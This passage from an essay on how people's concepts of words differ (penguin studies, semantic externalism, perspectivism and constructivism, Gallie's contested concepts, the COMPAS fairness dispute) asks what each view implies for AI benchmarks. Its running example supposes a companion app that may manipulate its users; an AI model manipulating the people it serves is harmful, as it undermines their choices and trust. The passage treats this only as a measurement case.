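with both integrals running from 0 to 1. The guesses therefore show that people don't know which of their answers are unusual, but they are weaker evidence of an irrational bias. Martí, Piantadosi and Kidd (2019), in *Same Words, Same Context, Different Meanings*, had earlier found clearer signs of overconfidence with other words. In that study, the second most common guess was that all 100 people would agree.

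### Different beliefs about the same penguins

Celeste Kidd, the 2023 study's senior author, said in Scientific American's *People Differ Widely in Their Understanding of Even a Simple Concept* that people disagree, for example, about whether penguins are heavy, presumably because they haven't lifted one. They may think penguins are heavy if they have watched them waddle, or light if they have learned that birds have light skeletons.

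This sounds like a difference in belief, since the two groups can weigh a penguin and find out who is right. They contradict each other only if they are both talking about penguins, because if each meant something different by the word, both could be right. The article notes that no one confuses penguins with albatrosses.

The objection is even stronger for the politicians. People have very different opinions of Joe Biden, but they use his name for the same man. The greater variety in the model's results for politicians is therefore poor evidence that their names vary more in meaning.

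The experiments measured what people associate with a word. They revealed little about people's pointers, in the terms of the cloud picture, because neither experiment asked anyone whether a particular thing was a penguin. Two people who disagree about whether penguins are heavy or graceful may still call exactly the same birds penguins.

Marti and colleagues mention theories on which the meaning of "Trump" depends on the features people associate with him. If a concept includes everything a person believes about its object, learning that penguins are heavy gives a person a new concept of penguins, and hardly any two people share a concept of anything. A less extreme theory could count only the central beliefs, but it would need a way to identify them, and the clustering model treats all the questions equally.

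Another problem with the similarity judgments is that people can reasonably compare animals in several ways. *Divergence in Word Meanings and its Consequence for Communication* (Duan and Lupyan, 2023) reports that 55% of people in the Marti data thought a seal was more similar to a penguin than to a whale. These people may understand seals correctly but give more weight to where an animal lives than to whether it is a mammal.

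Duan and Lupyan came closest to replicating the study. They asked people to compare animals in cases where biological kind suggested one answer and habitat or behaviour suggested another. Most people consistently favoured one kind of similarity. In a second experiment with 80 people, those who grouped animals by kind also tended to group artefacts by kind, for example by putting a train with a motorcycle rather than with a platform (correlation 0.33). Part of what looks like a personal concept of "seal" is therefore a general habit of favouring one kind of similarity, though this correlation leaves most of the variation unexplained.

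Another approach is to ask people what a word means. Durstewitz and Buehler (2026), in *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, had 125 people define nine nouns, including "plant", "jacket" and "game", in a sentence or so each. They used a language model to turn each definition into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings got similar lists. On a scale where 1 means identical, two people's definitions of "plant" had an average similarity of about 0.57. Definitions of "rose" and "flower" scored 0.60 against each other, so people's definitions of "plant" differed about as much as definitions of two different words.

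The researchers also tested whether the definitions predicted people's judgments. Participants chose which of two descriptions better matched their idea of a word, such as a tall oak or a small potted orchid for "plant". The researchers predicted that each person would choose the description closer to their own definition, and this was right 63.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Using someone else's definition was right 60.6% of the time, only 2.4 percentage points less. People define words in quite different ways, but these differences do little to predict which examples they find typical. This may be partly because a short sentence leaves out so much.

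### Experts and the world

An older philosophical argument holds that a person's beliefs about a thing do not settle what her word for it means. On this view, called semantic externalism, meaning depends partly on the world and on other speakers. In the 1970s Hilary Putnam defended it with a story about Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its lakes and taps is a different compound, which he calls XYZ. In 1750 nobody on either planet knows the liquid's chemical makeup, and a man on Earth and his double on Twin Earth have the same thoughts and experiences when they use the word "water". But the man on Earth is talking about H₂O and his double is talking about XYZ, so they mean different things by the word.

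People can also mean the same thing by a word while having very different ideas about it. Putnam said that he could not tell an elm from a beech, and that his concepts of the two trees were the same. His word "elm" still referred to elms because he could rely on people who knew the difference. He called this reliance the division of linguistic labour. A questionnaire about elms might well put Putnam and a botanist in different clusters, even though both use the word for the same trees.

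Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, made a similar argument about the role of the community. In his example, a man with arthritis thinks it has spread to his thigh, until his doctor tells him that arthritis affects only joints. Burge then imagines the same man, with the same body and history, in a community where doctors and dictionaries also use "arthritis" for some ailments outside the joints. There, the man's word doesn't mean arthritis, and his remark about his thigh is not the same mistake. Nothing inside him has changed, so the difference in what he thinks must come from the people around him.

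Philosophers still dispute this conclusion. One possible reply is that the man has his own concept, which covers thighs, and that what he told the doctor was true. McKinsey, in *Curing Folk Psychology of 'Arthritis'*, argues that Burge's example does not come close to showing what people claim it shows. Gertler (2012), in *Understanding the Internalism-Externalism Debate*, reports that philosophers had reached no consensus, and that a bare majority called themselves externalists in a 2009 survey.

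If Putnam and Burge are right, the penguin results are mostly about how people understand penguins, not what "penguin" means. The results would still matter. Durstewitz and Buehler separate a public concept from each person's private understanding of it, which affects what the person infers and does even when it is incomplete or mistaken. Duan and Lupyan found some evidence of such effects in a game where one player gave three clues to a word and another tried to guess it. Pairs who compared things in similar ways did slightly better, though the result was barely statistically significant.

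Externalism also works less well for a word like "manipulation", which has no recognized experts. People disagree about whether open guilt-trips count as manipulation, so a speaker who wants to defer has to choose whom to defer to. We therefore need a further argument before we can dismiss the differences between people's pointers as mistakes.

### When people have to apply the word

Better evidence about pointers comes from studies in which people judge whether a word applies. Duan and Lupyan describe one from 2000 by Suessbrick, Schober and Conrad, about a question from a US government survey: "Have you smoked at least 100 cigarettes in your entire life?" About half the respondents had counted only puffs they inhaled, and the others had counted all puffs. Twenty-three percent counted a cigarette only if they had finished it, while 54% counted one after a single puff. Two people with identical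 smoking histories could therefore give different answers even if neither had a false belief about cigarettes. Across the 37 concepts in the study, only 51% of respondents endorsed the majority interpretation.

People may also disagree because a case is borderline for everyone. Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2025), in *Two paths to variation in semantic judgments*, tried to separate this from differences in people's concepts. They had participants adjust cartoon faces to look as happy, as sad or as ambiguous as possible, then asked 684 other people to rate the emotions in them. People disagreed more about whether an ambiguous face was positive or negative, but their happiness ratings varied more for the happy faces than for the ambiguous ones. This suggests that judgments vary even in clear cases, though people who disagree about how happy a face looks may still agree that it is happy.

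These later studies used everyday nouns and faces, so the 2019 study by Martí and colleagues remains the most direct evidence on value words. Its 104 participants judged whether short descriptions fit a word or its opposite. Half were given political words, including fairness, justice, equality, freedom and honesty, and the other half common words such as "day" and "adult". For example, participants judged whether "making true but misleading statements" is honesty or dishonesty, and whether it is fair or unfair to pay none of your workers because you can't afford to pay them all. Using an earlier version of the clustering method, the study found about five variants for each word.

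People's concepts of the political words varied no more than their concepts of the common ones. This is surprising because *Idiosyncratic Tower of Babel* (Wang and Bi, 2021), a study in which 20 people judged 90 words, found that people differed more on more abstract words. The 2019 result probably reflects the choice of items. Martí and colleagues deliberately picked borderline cases for every word, such as dusk for "day" and a 17-year-old for "adult". Their method roughly estimates the greatest disagreement they could produce, not how often people disagree in ordinary use. Participants also could not answer "neither", so some of the disagreement may come from people who were unsure and had to pick a side.

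Value words also make it harder to tell a difference in concept from a difference in belief. In one item, participants judged whether it is justice or injustice when "a murderer is killed". Two people could agree that justice means giving people what they deserve, but answer differently because they disagree about what murderers deserve. The experiment would record this the same way as a disagreement about what "justice" means.

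## Perspectivism and constructivism

Two people who disagree about whether executing a murderer is justice may be seeing the same thing from different sides, or each may have given the word a slightly different meaning. Perspectivism is the view that people grasp a concept only from particular standpoints, none of which is complete. It allows that all these standpoints may be views of one thing. Constructivism is the view that people make a concept out of experience and practice, so no finished target existed before their pointers did. One would expect a cloud of overlapping pointers on either view, but the two views have different consequences for anyone who writes a test.

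### The stars and the W

The psychologist Ernst von Glasersfeld (1999), in *How Do We Mean?*, illustrates the difference with Cassiopeia, five stars near the Pole Star that look like a W. An observer who moved a few light years to one side would no longer see a W. One who moved fifty light years towards the stars would have only three of them left in front, which could form a triangle. So the shape depends on where the observer is. But an observer on Earth also has to supply the lines between the stars. The Greeks saw a queen's crown in the same five stars, and one could join them in other ways.

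Perspectivists and constructivists disagree about whether "manipulation" is more like the positions of stars or more like the shapes people draw between them. Perspectivists are interested in how the observer's position affects what they see. Two astronomers far enough apart get different pictures of the same stars, and by comparing the pictures they can work out how far away each star is, which neither could do alone. But comparing pictures can't show whether the stars are really a W or a crown, because people drew the lines to make something familiar, and it is these lines that interest constructivists.

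### Many views of one thing

Friedrich Nietzsche gave the best-known statement of perspectivism in 1887. He mocked the idea of a pure knower without will or feelings, comparing it to an eye that looks in no direction. All seeing is from some perspective, he wrote, but the more different eyes we bring to the same thing, the more complete and "objective" our idea of it becomes. He thought feelings help with this. For example, resentment from years of guilt-trips may help someone notice one that a calm onlooker misses. Nietzsche's advice to add perspectives makes sense only if they are all perspectives on the same thing.

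The philosopher of science Michela Massimi defends a modern version of perspectivism called perspectival realism. By a scientific perspective she means the actual practice of a scientific community at a particular time, including what its members claim to know, the tools they use and the principles by which they justify their methods. She includes local knowledge, such as what beekeepers in the Yucatán know about which plants bees use to make honey. In her view, the way people justify a claim depends on their perspective, but whether it is true depends on how the world is, so facts do not change from one community to another. Other communities can check the claim and keep or drop it.

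Massimi's theory is about scientific knowledge of the natural world. If beekeepers and botanists disagree about a plant, they can check their views by watching the bees. A perspectivist about "fairness" has to argue that there is something comparable for people to check their views against.

### Concepts that people make

The psychologist George Kelly proposed an early constructivist theory in 1955. In a passage quoted in *Introduction to PCP*, he writes that a person looks at the world through "transparent templets" that he creates and then tries to fit over realities. People use these templets, which Kelly called personal constructs, to predict what will happen, and they revise them when events prove the predictions misleading. (Personal constructs are different from the constructs that test designers want to measure.) Chiari and Nuzzo explain in *Constructive alternativism* that Kelly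 assumed all our present interpretations of the universe are open to revision or replacement. But his theory still includes a world whose events can prove those interpretations wrong.

Von Glasersfeld's version, radical constructivism, goes further. In *An Introduction to Radical Constructivism* (1984), he contrasts matching with fitting. Someone repairing a wall looks for paint that matches the colour already there, and most philosophers have wanted knowledge to match reality in this way. A key only has to fit the lock. Keys of quite different shapes can open the same door, so a key that works doesn't show what the lock looks like inside. Similarly, he thinks, the world rules out ideas that fail, but an idea that succeeds gives us no picture of the world beyond our experience.

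He also applies this to words. Telegraph operators receive the Morse code before they send anything, so both ends of the line have the same list. A child receives no such list for English, and has to connect the sounds she hears with pieces of her own experience. Other people's reactions push her towards uses that work. Von Glasersfeld argues that speakers' meanings become compatible as a result, but that calling them shared is misleading. They are compatible only as far as people's exchanges have tested them. This is very close to the cloud picture, in which two people communicate without trouble until an unusual case turns up.

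In *Why Private Meanings Are Incoherent*, Meyer (2008) asks what could make two people's private meanings compatible. He points out that, by von Glasersfeld's own account, the criteria must be public, because they lie in what people observably say and do. It is then hard to see what the private meanings add. This objection does not weaken the cloud picture much, because a pointer is a way of applying a word, which other people can observe. The picture requires only that these ways of applying the word differ.

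A second dispute is about who does the constructing. *Shaky Constructions* describes radical constructivism as the view that each individual constructs a world, including the other people in it. Social constructivists hold that a group creates its world together or inherits it. Von Glasersfeld (1991), in *Questions and Answers about Radical Constructivism*, replies that somebody has to construct the concept of "society" before anyone can use it to explain anything. The social version seems more plausible for a word like "manipulation", because nobody invents the word alone and a child first meets it when other people are already using it.

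The social version also shows that something can be both made and real. The philosopher Haslanger gives the example of cockapoos, dogs that exist because people wanted them and bred them. They are still real animals, and they help explain their owners' moods and purchases. She suggests that a kind is whatever plays a role in good explanations, even if it depends on minds.

If so, a person can be wrong about something that people made. Offside in football exists only because people wrote a rule, but a newcomer who thinks it means leaving the pitch is mistaken. A community's practice can therefore give each new learner a target, even though the target didn't exist before the practice. But the practice has to be reasonably uniform. It isn't uniform in borderline cases of "manipulation", and no governing body has written a rule to settle them.

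### Relativism and "anything goes"

Critics often suspect both views of relativism. A relativist about "manipulation" thinks whether an act is manipulation depends on the standpoint of the person judging it, so two people who seem to contradict each other can both be right. Someone who thinks anything goes makes the stronger claim that no use of the word can be wrong.

Perspectivists need not accept either claim. Massimi explicitly denies that truth is relative to a perspective. A community with its own methods can still be wrong about a plant.

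Constructivists can also deny that anything goes. Von Glasersfeld says that we can't construct concepts and theories however we like, because some work and others don't. He calls the ones that work viable and replaces truth with viability. For example, a child who thinks that every lie is manipulation will give her friends confusing warnings, and they will correct her.

Relativism is harder for him to avoid, because several concepts can be viable at once. People can warn their friends, raise their children and complain about advertisers whether or not they think manipulation requires intent. If the only standard is whether a concept works, neither concept of manipulation is better than the other. Viability therefore narrows the cloud of conceptions but does not reduce it to one.

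3:16 AM's *(Radical) Constructivism* raises a different problem, which is that "viable" has the same difficulties as "true". For instance, how can anyone tell whether an idea works or only seems to? Von Glasersfeld's answer is that it either does what we expect of it or it doesn't. That answer is good enough for a key, which we expect to open a lock, but with a value word, people also disagree about what to expect of it. A regulator may want a definition of manipulation that a court can apply, while a parent may want one that gives an early warning.

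One of von Glasersfeld's own examples is awkward for his view. He says scientists usually discard a hypothesis that makes too many new assumptions, whether or not it works, and that they did this to Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift. It took a lot of new evidence to change their minds. Von Glasersfeld thinks we know nothing about a world beyond our experience, so he can't simply draw the natural conclusion that the continents were moving whatever geologists thought, and that Wegener was therefore right all along.

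Most readers will be realists about continents, but they can still be constructivists about "manipulation". The continents were drifting whether or not anyone had a theory about it. When people disagree only about whether to call a guilt-trip manipulation, it is much less obvious that there is any further fact that could make one of them right.

### The argument from differing experience

The usual route to the cloud picture is an argument from how people learn words:

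1. People learn a word from different experience.
2. Their experience shapes how they apply it.
3. No standpoint is privileged.
4. So no single definition is the concept.

People almost certainly learn words from different experiences, but the resulting differences in meaning might not last. Von Glasersfeld notes that "the boy hit the ball" makes British people imagine a tennis racket or a golf club, and Americans a baseball bat, though they all agree that he hit it. When he compares languages, he finds that people sooner or later notice and correct differences over things they can see and handle. Differences over abstract words can last much longer. For example, he thinks the English word "representation", which translators have used for Kant's *Vorstellung*, has misled English readers by suggesting that there must be an original. This gives some reason to expect larger lasting differences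 in what people mean by "fairness" than in what they mean by "ball".

The claim that experience shapes how people apply a word needs more support than it usually gets. EBSCO's *Personal construct theory* illustrates Kelly's view with someone who was bitten by a dog as a child and fears all dogs until a friend's gentle dog changes their mind. These experiences changed the person's opinion of dogs, but not which animals they call dogs. The penguin studies had the same problem.

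Translation provides a better example. A German speaker uses *schlagen* if a boy hits a ball with a bat, *treffen* if he hits it with an arrow, and *stossen auf* if he runs into it on his bicycle. An English speaker who learns German has to sort hits in a new way, so here experience does change which cases a word covers. The evidence within one language is less direct. For example, we know that people disagree about what counts as smoking a cigarette, but we don't know that they disagree because they learned the word from different smokers. Factors other than experience could also shape a pointer. A salesman, for instance, may think that manipulation requires a lie because it is in his interest to think so.

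The claim that no standpoint is privileged is the weakest part of the argument, and it can mean several things. If it means only that nobody's view is complete, it is plausible, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. A mountain has one shape even though a walker on its north side cannot see the south side.

Perspectivism is false if it means that nobody's view is better than anybody else's. A botanist is better than the rest of us at telling elms from beeches. A child who thinks that manipulation means lying is mistaken, and any competent adult can correct her. Someone who calls a salesman honest only because she doesn't know he was hiding his purpose has the facts wrong, and she will probably change her verdict when she learns them.

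Expertise can also help with value words. A psychologist may know whether guilt stops people from thinking things through, and someone who has lived with a manipulator may recognize a tactic that others miss. But knowing what happened and how it worked doesn't settle whether an influence has to be hidden to count as manipulation, and there are no recognized experts to defer to on that question.

A more defensible premise is that once people know the facts and have cleared up plain errors, no standpoint has authority over the fringe. Nobody would then be in a position to announce the one correct definition, but there could still be one, just as the mountain would have a shape even if nobody could see all of it. The original conclusion also requires the premise that only people's use of the word determines what it covers, which constructivists accept but perspectivists don't have to. So the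 argument from experience can support a perspectivist view of "manipulation", but it can't establish constructivism without assuming a good part of it.

### A real pattern that people describe badly

The strongest opponents of the cloud picture accept that nobody has found the definitions, but they argue that this doesn't matter because a word like "good" may still refer to a real pattern in the world that people describe imperfectly.

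Alignment researchers have argued about this using trees as an example. People would give different answers about whether an acorn, a seedling in a plastic bag, a fallen trunk, or a log without its bark is a tree, and one person might answer differently on different days. Someone who believes in real patterns can accept this. On this view, trees form a cluster in the world, and a person can know exactly what the cluster is like and still be unsure whether something at its edge is a tree.

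A simple statistical case shows how a concept can have a fringe even when it has a precise target. Suppose a park has equal numbers of shrubs and trees, and we know the distribution of heights for each perfectly. Both distributions are bell curves with the same spread, but the shrubs' curve is centred on 2 metres and the trees' on 12 metres. If all we know about a plant is that it is 7 metres tall, it is exactly as likely to be a shrub as a tree, and studying the curves further will not help us tell which it is.

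There are good reasons to believe that trees form a cluster. Children learn the word from a few examples, too few to rule out every strange meaning, so they must already divide up the world in roughly the right way. A people isolated for thousands of years would surely have a word for trees, if they had trees. The concept is also useful for prediction, because someone who examines a few trees learns about the rest. She can even learn about saplings by cutting up logs. If "tree" were two concepts, one that included logs and another that included saplings, she would have no reason to expect what she learned from logs to apply to saplings.

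Sceptics reply that people can make up a label that names nothing, and that there is no unique way to match a word to a pattern. Two learners with limited data can divide the same world differently. For example, one might have a category for all plants with woody stems but none for trees. Believers in real patterns expect most learners to form similar categories eventually, because they are all learning from the same world.

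One proposed test of whether a word names a pattern that exists in the world is to put two people in separate but identical rooms and see if they consistently point to the same thing. Trees would pass this test, but so would offside, because two football fans who had learned the same rule would usually pick out the same player. Agreement is better evidence of a natural pattern when people did not learn the word from each other. People isolated from each other would have words for trees but not for offside. They would presumably have words for tricking people, but we can't tell whether those words would cover a father who openly makes his daughter feel guilty.

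Prediction is a more promising test for "manipulation". Perhaps in all the clear cases the influence stops working once the victim notices it. That would be a useful fact about a real pattern, and we could ask which fringe cases share it. The salesman's hidden appeal to fear probably does, but the guilt-trip doesn't, since nothing was hidden from Janice and she still cancelled her trip. So "manipulation" may cover two real patterns, or a single deeper one such as inducing a mistake, as Noggle suggests.

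Some researchers go further and think that "human values" refers to a pattern as definite as "flower" does, though one that is harder to point at. They note that people revise their ideas of their own values as they learn more, and they take the target to be whatever these revisions are heading towards. This idea is attractive, but it assumes that the revisions converge. If two people learned everything relevant and still ended up with different ideas of their values, there would be two targets.

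In *Dialogue*, a 2026 conversation, the AI researchers Davidad and Gabriel discuss whether good is itself a "natural abstraction", roughly a concept that very different minds would arrive at because of how the world is. Davidad thinks it is. He believes that language models came to grasp it somewhere between the ability levels of GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 (late 2025), and that they no longer just mirror human values. Gabriel thinks that neither humans nor models have discovered any such abstraction.

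Davidad compares goodness to the integral in mathematics. People could calculate the area of a circle many centuries before anyone defined an integral, so the lack of a definition today does not show that there is nothing to define. Gabriel replies that if morality were like that, we would already have agreed solutions to whole classes of moral problems. Davidad suggests the rights to life and property as examples, but Gabriel points out that they need many qualifications. He would be more impressed by lasting, widely understood solutions to old disputes such as abortion and euthanasia. Davidad predicts that much of the confusion about the classic moral dilemmas will have dissolved by 2032.

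The evidence for Davidad's view is weak so far. He says he regained his confidence in it by talking to language models, and Gabriel worries that long conversations with any source change what a person finds convincing. The models also learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so when they agree with people about what is good, they are more like the second football fan than the isolated people. One commenter adds that early versions of the Chinese model DeepSeek gave more moralistic answers about drug use when asked in Russian. We would expect this if a model had picked up the outlook of the people who write in each language, though a single report doesn't establish much.

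The natural-pattern view remains a serious alternative, particularly for the core of a concept. But it is a weaker defense of definitions than it may seem, because even if "manipulation" names a real cluster, there may be no right answer about whether a case at the edge of the cluster counts as manipulation.

### What each view implies for a test

The hundred people from the earlier example show what is at stake. Forty-five of them said that the companion app manipulates its users, and 55 said that it doesn't. Suppose first that there is a shared target, so that one of these groups is wrong. Suppose also that each person judges independently and is right 60% of the time, and that we start with even odds. Each "no" then multiplies the odds against manipulation by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each "yes" divides them by 1.5. The odds against become

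1.5⁵⁵ / 1.5⁴⁵ = 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58

to 1. An almost even split has turned into near certainty that the app does not manipulate anyone.

This result is suspect because it assumes that the hundred people answer independently. They hold only three conceptions, and everyone who holds the same one gives the same answer. If we count each conception as a single witness who is right 60% of the time, there are two votes for manipulation and one against. The odds are then 1.5 to 1 that the app manipulates its users, which reverses the earlier verdict. So even someone who believes in a shared target has to find out how people arrived at their answers before combining them.

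Now suppose that there is no shared target. The 45 people are not mistaken, and the figure of 45% only describes the group. If the hundred are a random sample from a large population, it will typically be within about 5 percentage points of the population's share, and a sample of ten thousand would reduce this to about half a point. But no sample, however large, will reveal whether the app "really" manipulates people. Builders who put "not manipulation" in the answer key have made a choice, even if they made it by counting votes. (Keeping every annotator's label, a practice called data perspectivism, postpones this choice and does not depend on either view.)

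A word may also cover several real things. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, describe a similar split over intelligence. Those they call realists think that intelligence is one capacity, so they are willing to combine scores from different domains. One well-known definition takes a weighted sum

w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + …

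where each V is how well a system does in one environment and each w is that environment's weight. Pluralists think that there are many capacities with no common scale, so they report the scores separately. Desert ants, for example, find their way home by keeping track of distance and direction, a method that would serve them badly in a forest. If "manipulation" covers both trickery and pressure, and these have little in common, a single manipulation score has the same problem. The weights would decide which of two models came out as more manipulative, and nothing in the world would fix the weights.

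Oldenburg and colleagues also describe a difficulty for pluralists. If every way of coping with an environment counts as intelligence, the word applies to everything that survives and explains nothing. Someone who accepted every pointer for "manipulation" would face the same difficulty, since any attempt to influence anybody would count as manipulation under at least one of them. A concept avoids this difficulty if people agree on its core cases. Nearly everyone agrees that open, honest argument is not manipulation, so a test can hold models to that judgment without choosing among rival conceptions.

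Believing that there is something definite to measure doesn't make a test of it accurate, either. Davidad is as confident as anyone that goodness is something definite, but he thinks question-and-answer benchmarks don't capture it at all.

If people make their concepts through use, the choice of definition can also change the concept itself. Suppose a popular benchmark defines manipulation as requiring intent. Developers who want good scores train their models to fit that definition, and the models then use the word that way in conversation. People who learn the word partly from those conversations will tend to require intent as well. In twenty years the benchmark's definition might closely match ordinary usage, but because the benchmark helped to produce that usage, the match would not be evidence that the definition was right at the start.

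The justification that the builders owe the public therefore depends on which view is correct. Haslanger (2020), in *How Not to Change the Subject*, distinguishes epistemic amelioration (roughly, improving our understanding of what a concept already covers) from semantic amelioration (roughly, changing what it covers). She argues that changing a concept so that it serves its purpose better is coherent and sometimes worthwhile. Builders who think that manipulation was always intentional have to show that their definition is more accurate than its rivals. If they think the matter was open, they have to explain what their definition is for. They should also say whom it would disadvantage, such as the lonely users of the companion app, whose complaint the test would no longer classify as one about manipulation.

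## Contested value concepts

People who know the same facts can still disagree about what is fair. Suppose a mother asks her family to divide £100,000 fairly between her two children after her death. The daughter gave up paid work for ten years to look after her, and the son cannot pay his rent. The whole family knows this, but the daughter thinks a fair division would reward what she did, the son thinks it would give more to whoever needs more, and their uncle thinks it would give them half each. No expert could settle the question by examining the inheritance more closely, whereas someone who thinks that penguins are light can weigh one, and someone who can't tell whether a strange bird is a penguin can ask a zoologist.

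They also have a reason to care how the word is defined. Calling a division unfair makes a complaint that other people are expected to answer, so the daughter could lose out if everyone adopted a definition that ignores past sacrifices. Hardly anyone loses out when zoologists change which birds belong to a group.

### Gallie's conditions

In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, the philosopher W. B. Gallie (1956) contrasts two arguments people might have about a picture. If they disagree about whether the artist used oils or tempera, they still agree about what it means to paint in oils. But if they disagree about whether the picture is a work of art, they may well have different ideas of what "work of art" properly covers. Gallie calls a concept essentially contested when its proper use "inevitably involves endless disputes" about what that use is.

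He illustrates this with an imaginary championship in a game like skittles, which has no points, no judges and no season. One team bowls for speed, another for direction, and others for swerve or spin. Each team's supporters call it "the champions" because they think it plays the game best. Gallie then gives seven conditions:

1. The concept is appraisive, meaning that it credits something with being a valued achievement.
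2. The achievement has several parts, though people value it as a whole.
3. People can reasonably rank the parts in different orders of importance.
4. What counts as the achievement can change with circumstances in ways nobody can predict.
5. Each party knows that others contest its use of the word, and has some appreciation of their criteria.
6. All the parties acknowledge the authority of an original exemplar, such as a team whose play they all try to continue.
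7. It is plausible that competition between the parties keeps the exemplar's achievement alive or develops it as well as possible.

The conditions up to mutual recognition define the idea, but they also fit people who are merely confused and use one word for two different things. An objector might say this of the bowlers, since perhaps one team is playing a speed game and another an accuracy game. Gallie adds two conditions, the exemplar and the benefits of competition, to rule out such confusion.

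Fairness meets the defining conditions quite well. It is a word of praise, and it has parts, such as equality, reward for contribution and help for those in need, which the family ranks differently. Gallie finds a similar split in "social justice", between giving people what they merit and having people cooperate to provide the necessities of a worthwhile life and share them among all who cooperate. He thinks any morality worthy of the name includes both, and points to the parables of the talents and the vineyard. Fairness is also an open concept, since people in 1956 had little reason to ask what would make a computer's risk scores fair.

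Mutual recognition is more doubtful. Philosophers and campaigners know that others dispute their idea of fairness, but the survey participants who overestimated how many people agreed with them suggest that ordinary speakers often don't. The exemplar condition fits worst, because no original fair act exists that everybody is trying to continue. Gallie has the same problem with art, and for democracy he settles for a vague tradition of revolts and reforms against inequality. Perhaps the core cases can serve as the exemplar for fairness. The daughter, the son and the uncle would all agree that a judge who takes bribes is unfair, and each could argue that their own view best explains why. The benefits of competition are also uncertain, since Gallie admits that rivalry over a word may just make conflicts worse.

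(Strictly, "manipulation" fails the very first condition, because it names something people condemn. One has to stretch Gallie's account to cover words for wrongs, though the rest of it carries over easily enough.)

The most useful part of his account is his answer to people who think an endless argument can't be rational. Suppose a supporter of the accurate bowlers is already wavering, and a brilliant display by the fast team wins him over. His more loyal friends don't switch sides, but they are slightly shaken and now think their own team has to respond. The display was a reason for all of them, but it was decisive only for him. Similarly, the uncle might change his mind when he learns what the daughter's ten years were like, and the son might concede that those years matter while still thinking that his rent matters more.

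Gallie is less convincing when he claims that these disputes are endless. His conditions give good reasons to expect a dispute to last, but people sometimes stop defending a use of a value word. Few people would now call a society fair if it kept slaves, though many once did.

### Words that describe and judge

Philosophers call concepts like courage and cruelty "thick" because they both describe and evaluate. Someone who calls a person courageous is saying, roughly, that she faced danger for a worthwhile end, and is usually also admiring her for it. "Thin" concepts like good and right express approval but give little idea of what the thing is like. Fairness is somewhere in between. It concerns how people are treated relative to one another, which makes it more specific than goodness but much less specific than courage.

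Value concepts would be easier to define if the descriptive part of their meaning could be separated from the approval they express. Some philosophers think this is possible in principle. Others think the evaluation guides where people apply the word, so nobody could predict its use in new cases without understanding what its users care about. The inheritance example gives some support to the second view. The son concludes that equal shares would be unfair because he thinks they would be wrong in this case. Someone who had learned only a reasonable-looking description of fairness, such as "dividing things equally", would not see why he drew that conclusion.

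In 2013 Joshua Knobe, Sandeep Prasada and George Newman described another kind of concept that mixes description and evaluation, which they called a dual-character concept. A person who paints for a living is an artist in the ordinary descriptive sense, but someone might say that he isn't a true artist because he turns out whatever sells and has no commitment to making meaningful work. A bus driver who paints at night might be a true artist without being one by profession. "Artist" has two separate sets of criteria, and a person can meet either without the other, whereas in "cruel" the description and the evaluation come together. "Penguin" has no second set of criteria, so people don't say that a bird is technically a penguin but not a true one.

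Most research on dual-character concepts concerns social roles such as scientist and colleague, so it is uncertain whether "fair" is one, though people sometimes use it that way. A landlord who follows every published rule in choosing a tenant has been fair in one sense, but a person might add that the outcome wasn't really fair because the rules favoured people with rich parents. The disagreement is then within one person, who could honestly answer either yes or no when asked whether the choice was fair.

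### One concept, many conceptions

John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), separates the concept of justice from conceptions of it. The concept is that institutions are just when they make no arbitrary distinctions between persons in assigning basic rights and duties, and when their rules strike a proper balance between competing claims. People with very different views can agree on this. A conception is a view about which distinctions are arbitrary and which balance is proper. The daughter and the son could both accept Rawls's concept and still disagree about the money.

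Ronald Dworkin uses the distinction to explain what people do when they give instructions. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), he imagines a father who tells his children not to treat others unfairly. The father no doubt has examples in mind, but he doesn't mean that his children must always follow them. If a child later persuades him that something he used to think fair was unfair, he will say that his instruction covered it all along. He asked them to follow the concept of fairness, not his own conception of it. Wittgenstein's speaker also left much open when he asked someone to teach the children a game, and he was dismayed to find them gambling. But he could have said what he meant, whereas the father in Dworkin's example expects his children to work out what is fair by moral argument.

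Rawls's concept is a sentence that everyone can accept, whereas the core of a cloud is a set of cases on which everyone agrees. People can agree on the sentence without agreeing on the cases, or the reverse. Two people might both condemn "arbitrary distinctions" but disagree about every actual distinction. Dworkin's father also thinks he could be wrong, so he treats his conception as an attempt to get something right, and a collection of people's uses doesn't by itself contain anything to get right. A believer in the cloud can still explain the father's attitude as a willingness to revise his use in response to reasons.

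### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known argument over fairness in AI concerns COMPAS, a tool made by Northpointe that American courts have used in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. It scores defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10, using a questionnaire that does not ask about race. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compares the scores of 7,214 people in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. ProPublica counted any score of 5 or more as higher risk and any new arrest as reoffending, except for minor matters such as traffic tickets.

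Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of Black defendants had received a higher-risk score, compared with 23% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were more likely to have received a low score (48%, compared with 28% of Black defendants). ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black people.

Northpointe replied that a higher-risk score was about equally reliable for Black and white defendants. By ProPublica's own count, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants with such a score reoffended. Other researchers found that each score from 1 to 10 corresponded to about the same rate of reoffending in both groups, a property called calibration.

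ProPublica and Northpointe each had a reasonable conception of fairness. ProPublica's requires equal error rates, so that people who behave the same way are equally likely to be labeled wrongly. Northpointe's requires equal precision, so that a label means the same thing whoever receives it. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed why Northpointe could not have satisfied both.

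Let p be a group's base rate, the share of its members who reoffend. Let FNR be the miss rate, the share of reoffenders whom the tool labels low risk, and let PPV be the precision, the share of people labelled high risk who reoffend. In a group of N people, the tool correctly flags pN(1 − FNR). For every PPV people it flags correctly, it flags 1 − PPV wrongly, so the number of false alarms is pN(1 − FNR)(1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing this by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

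FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

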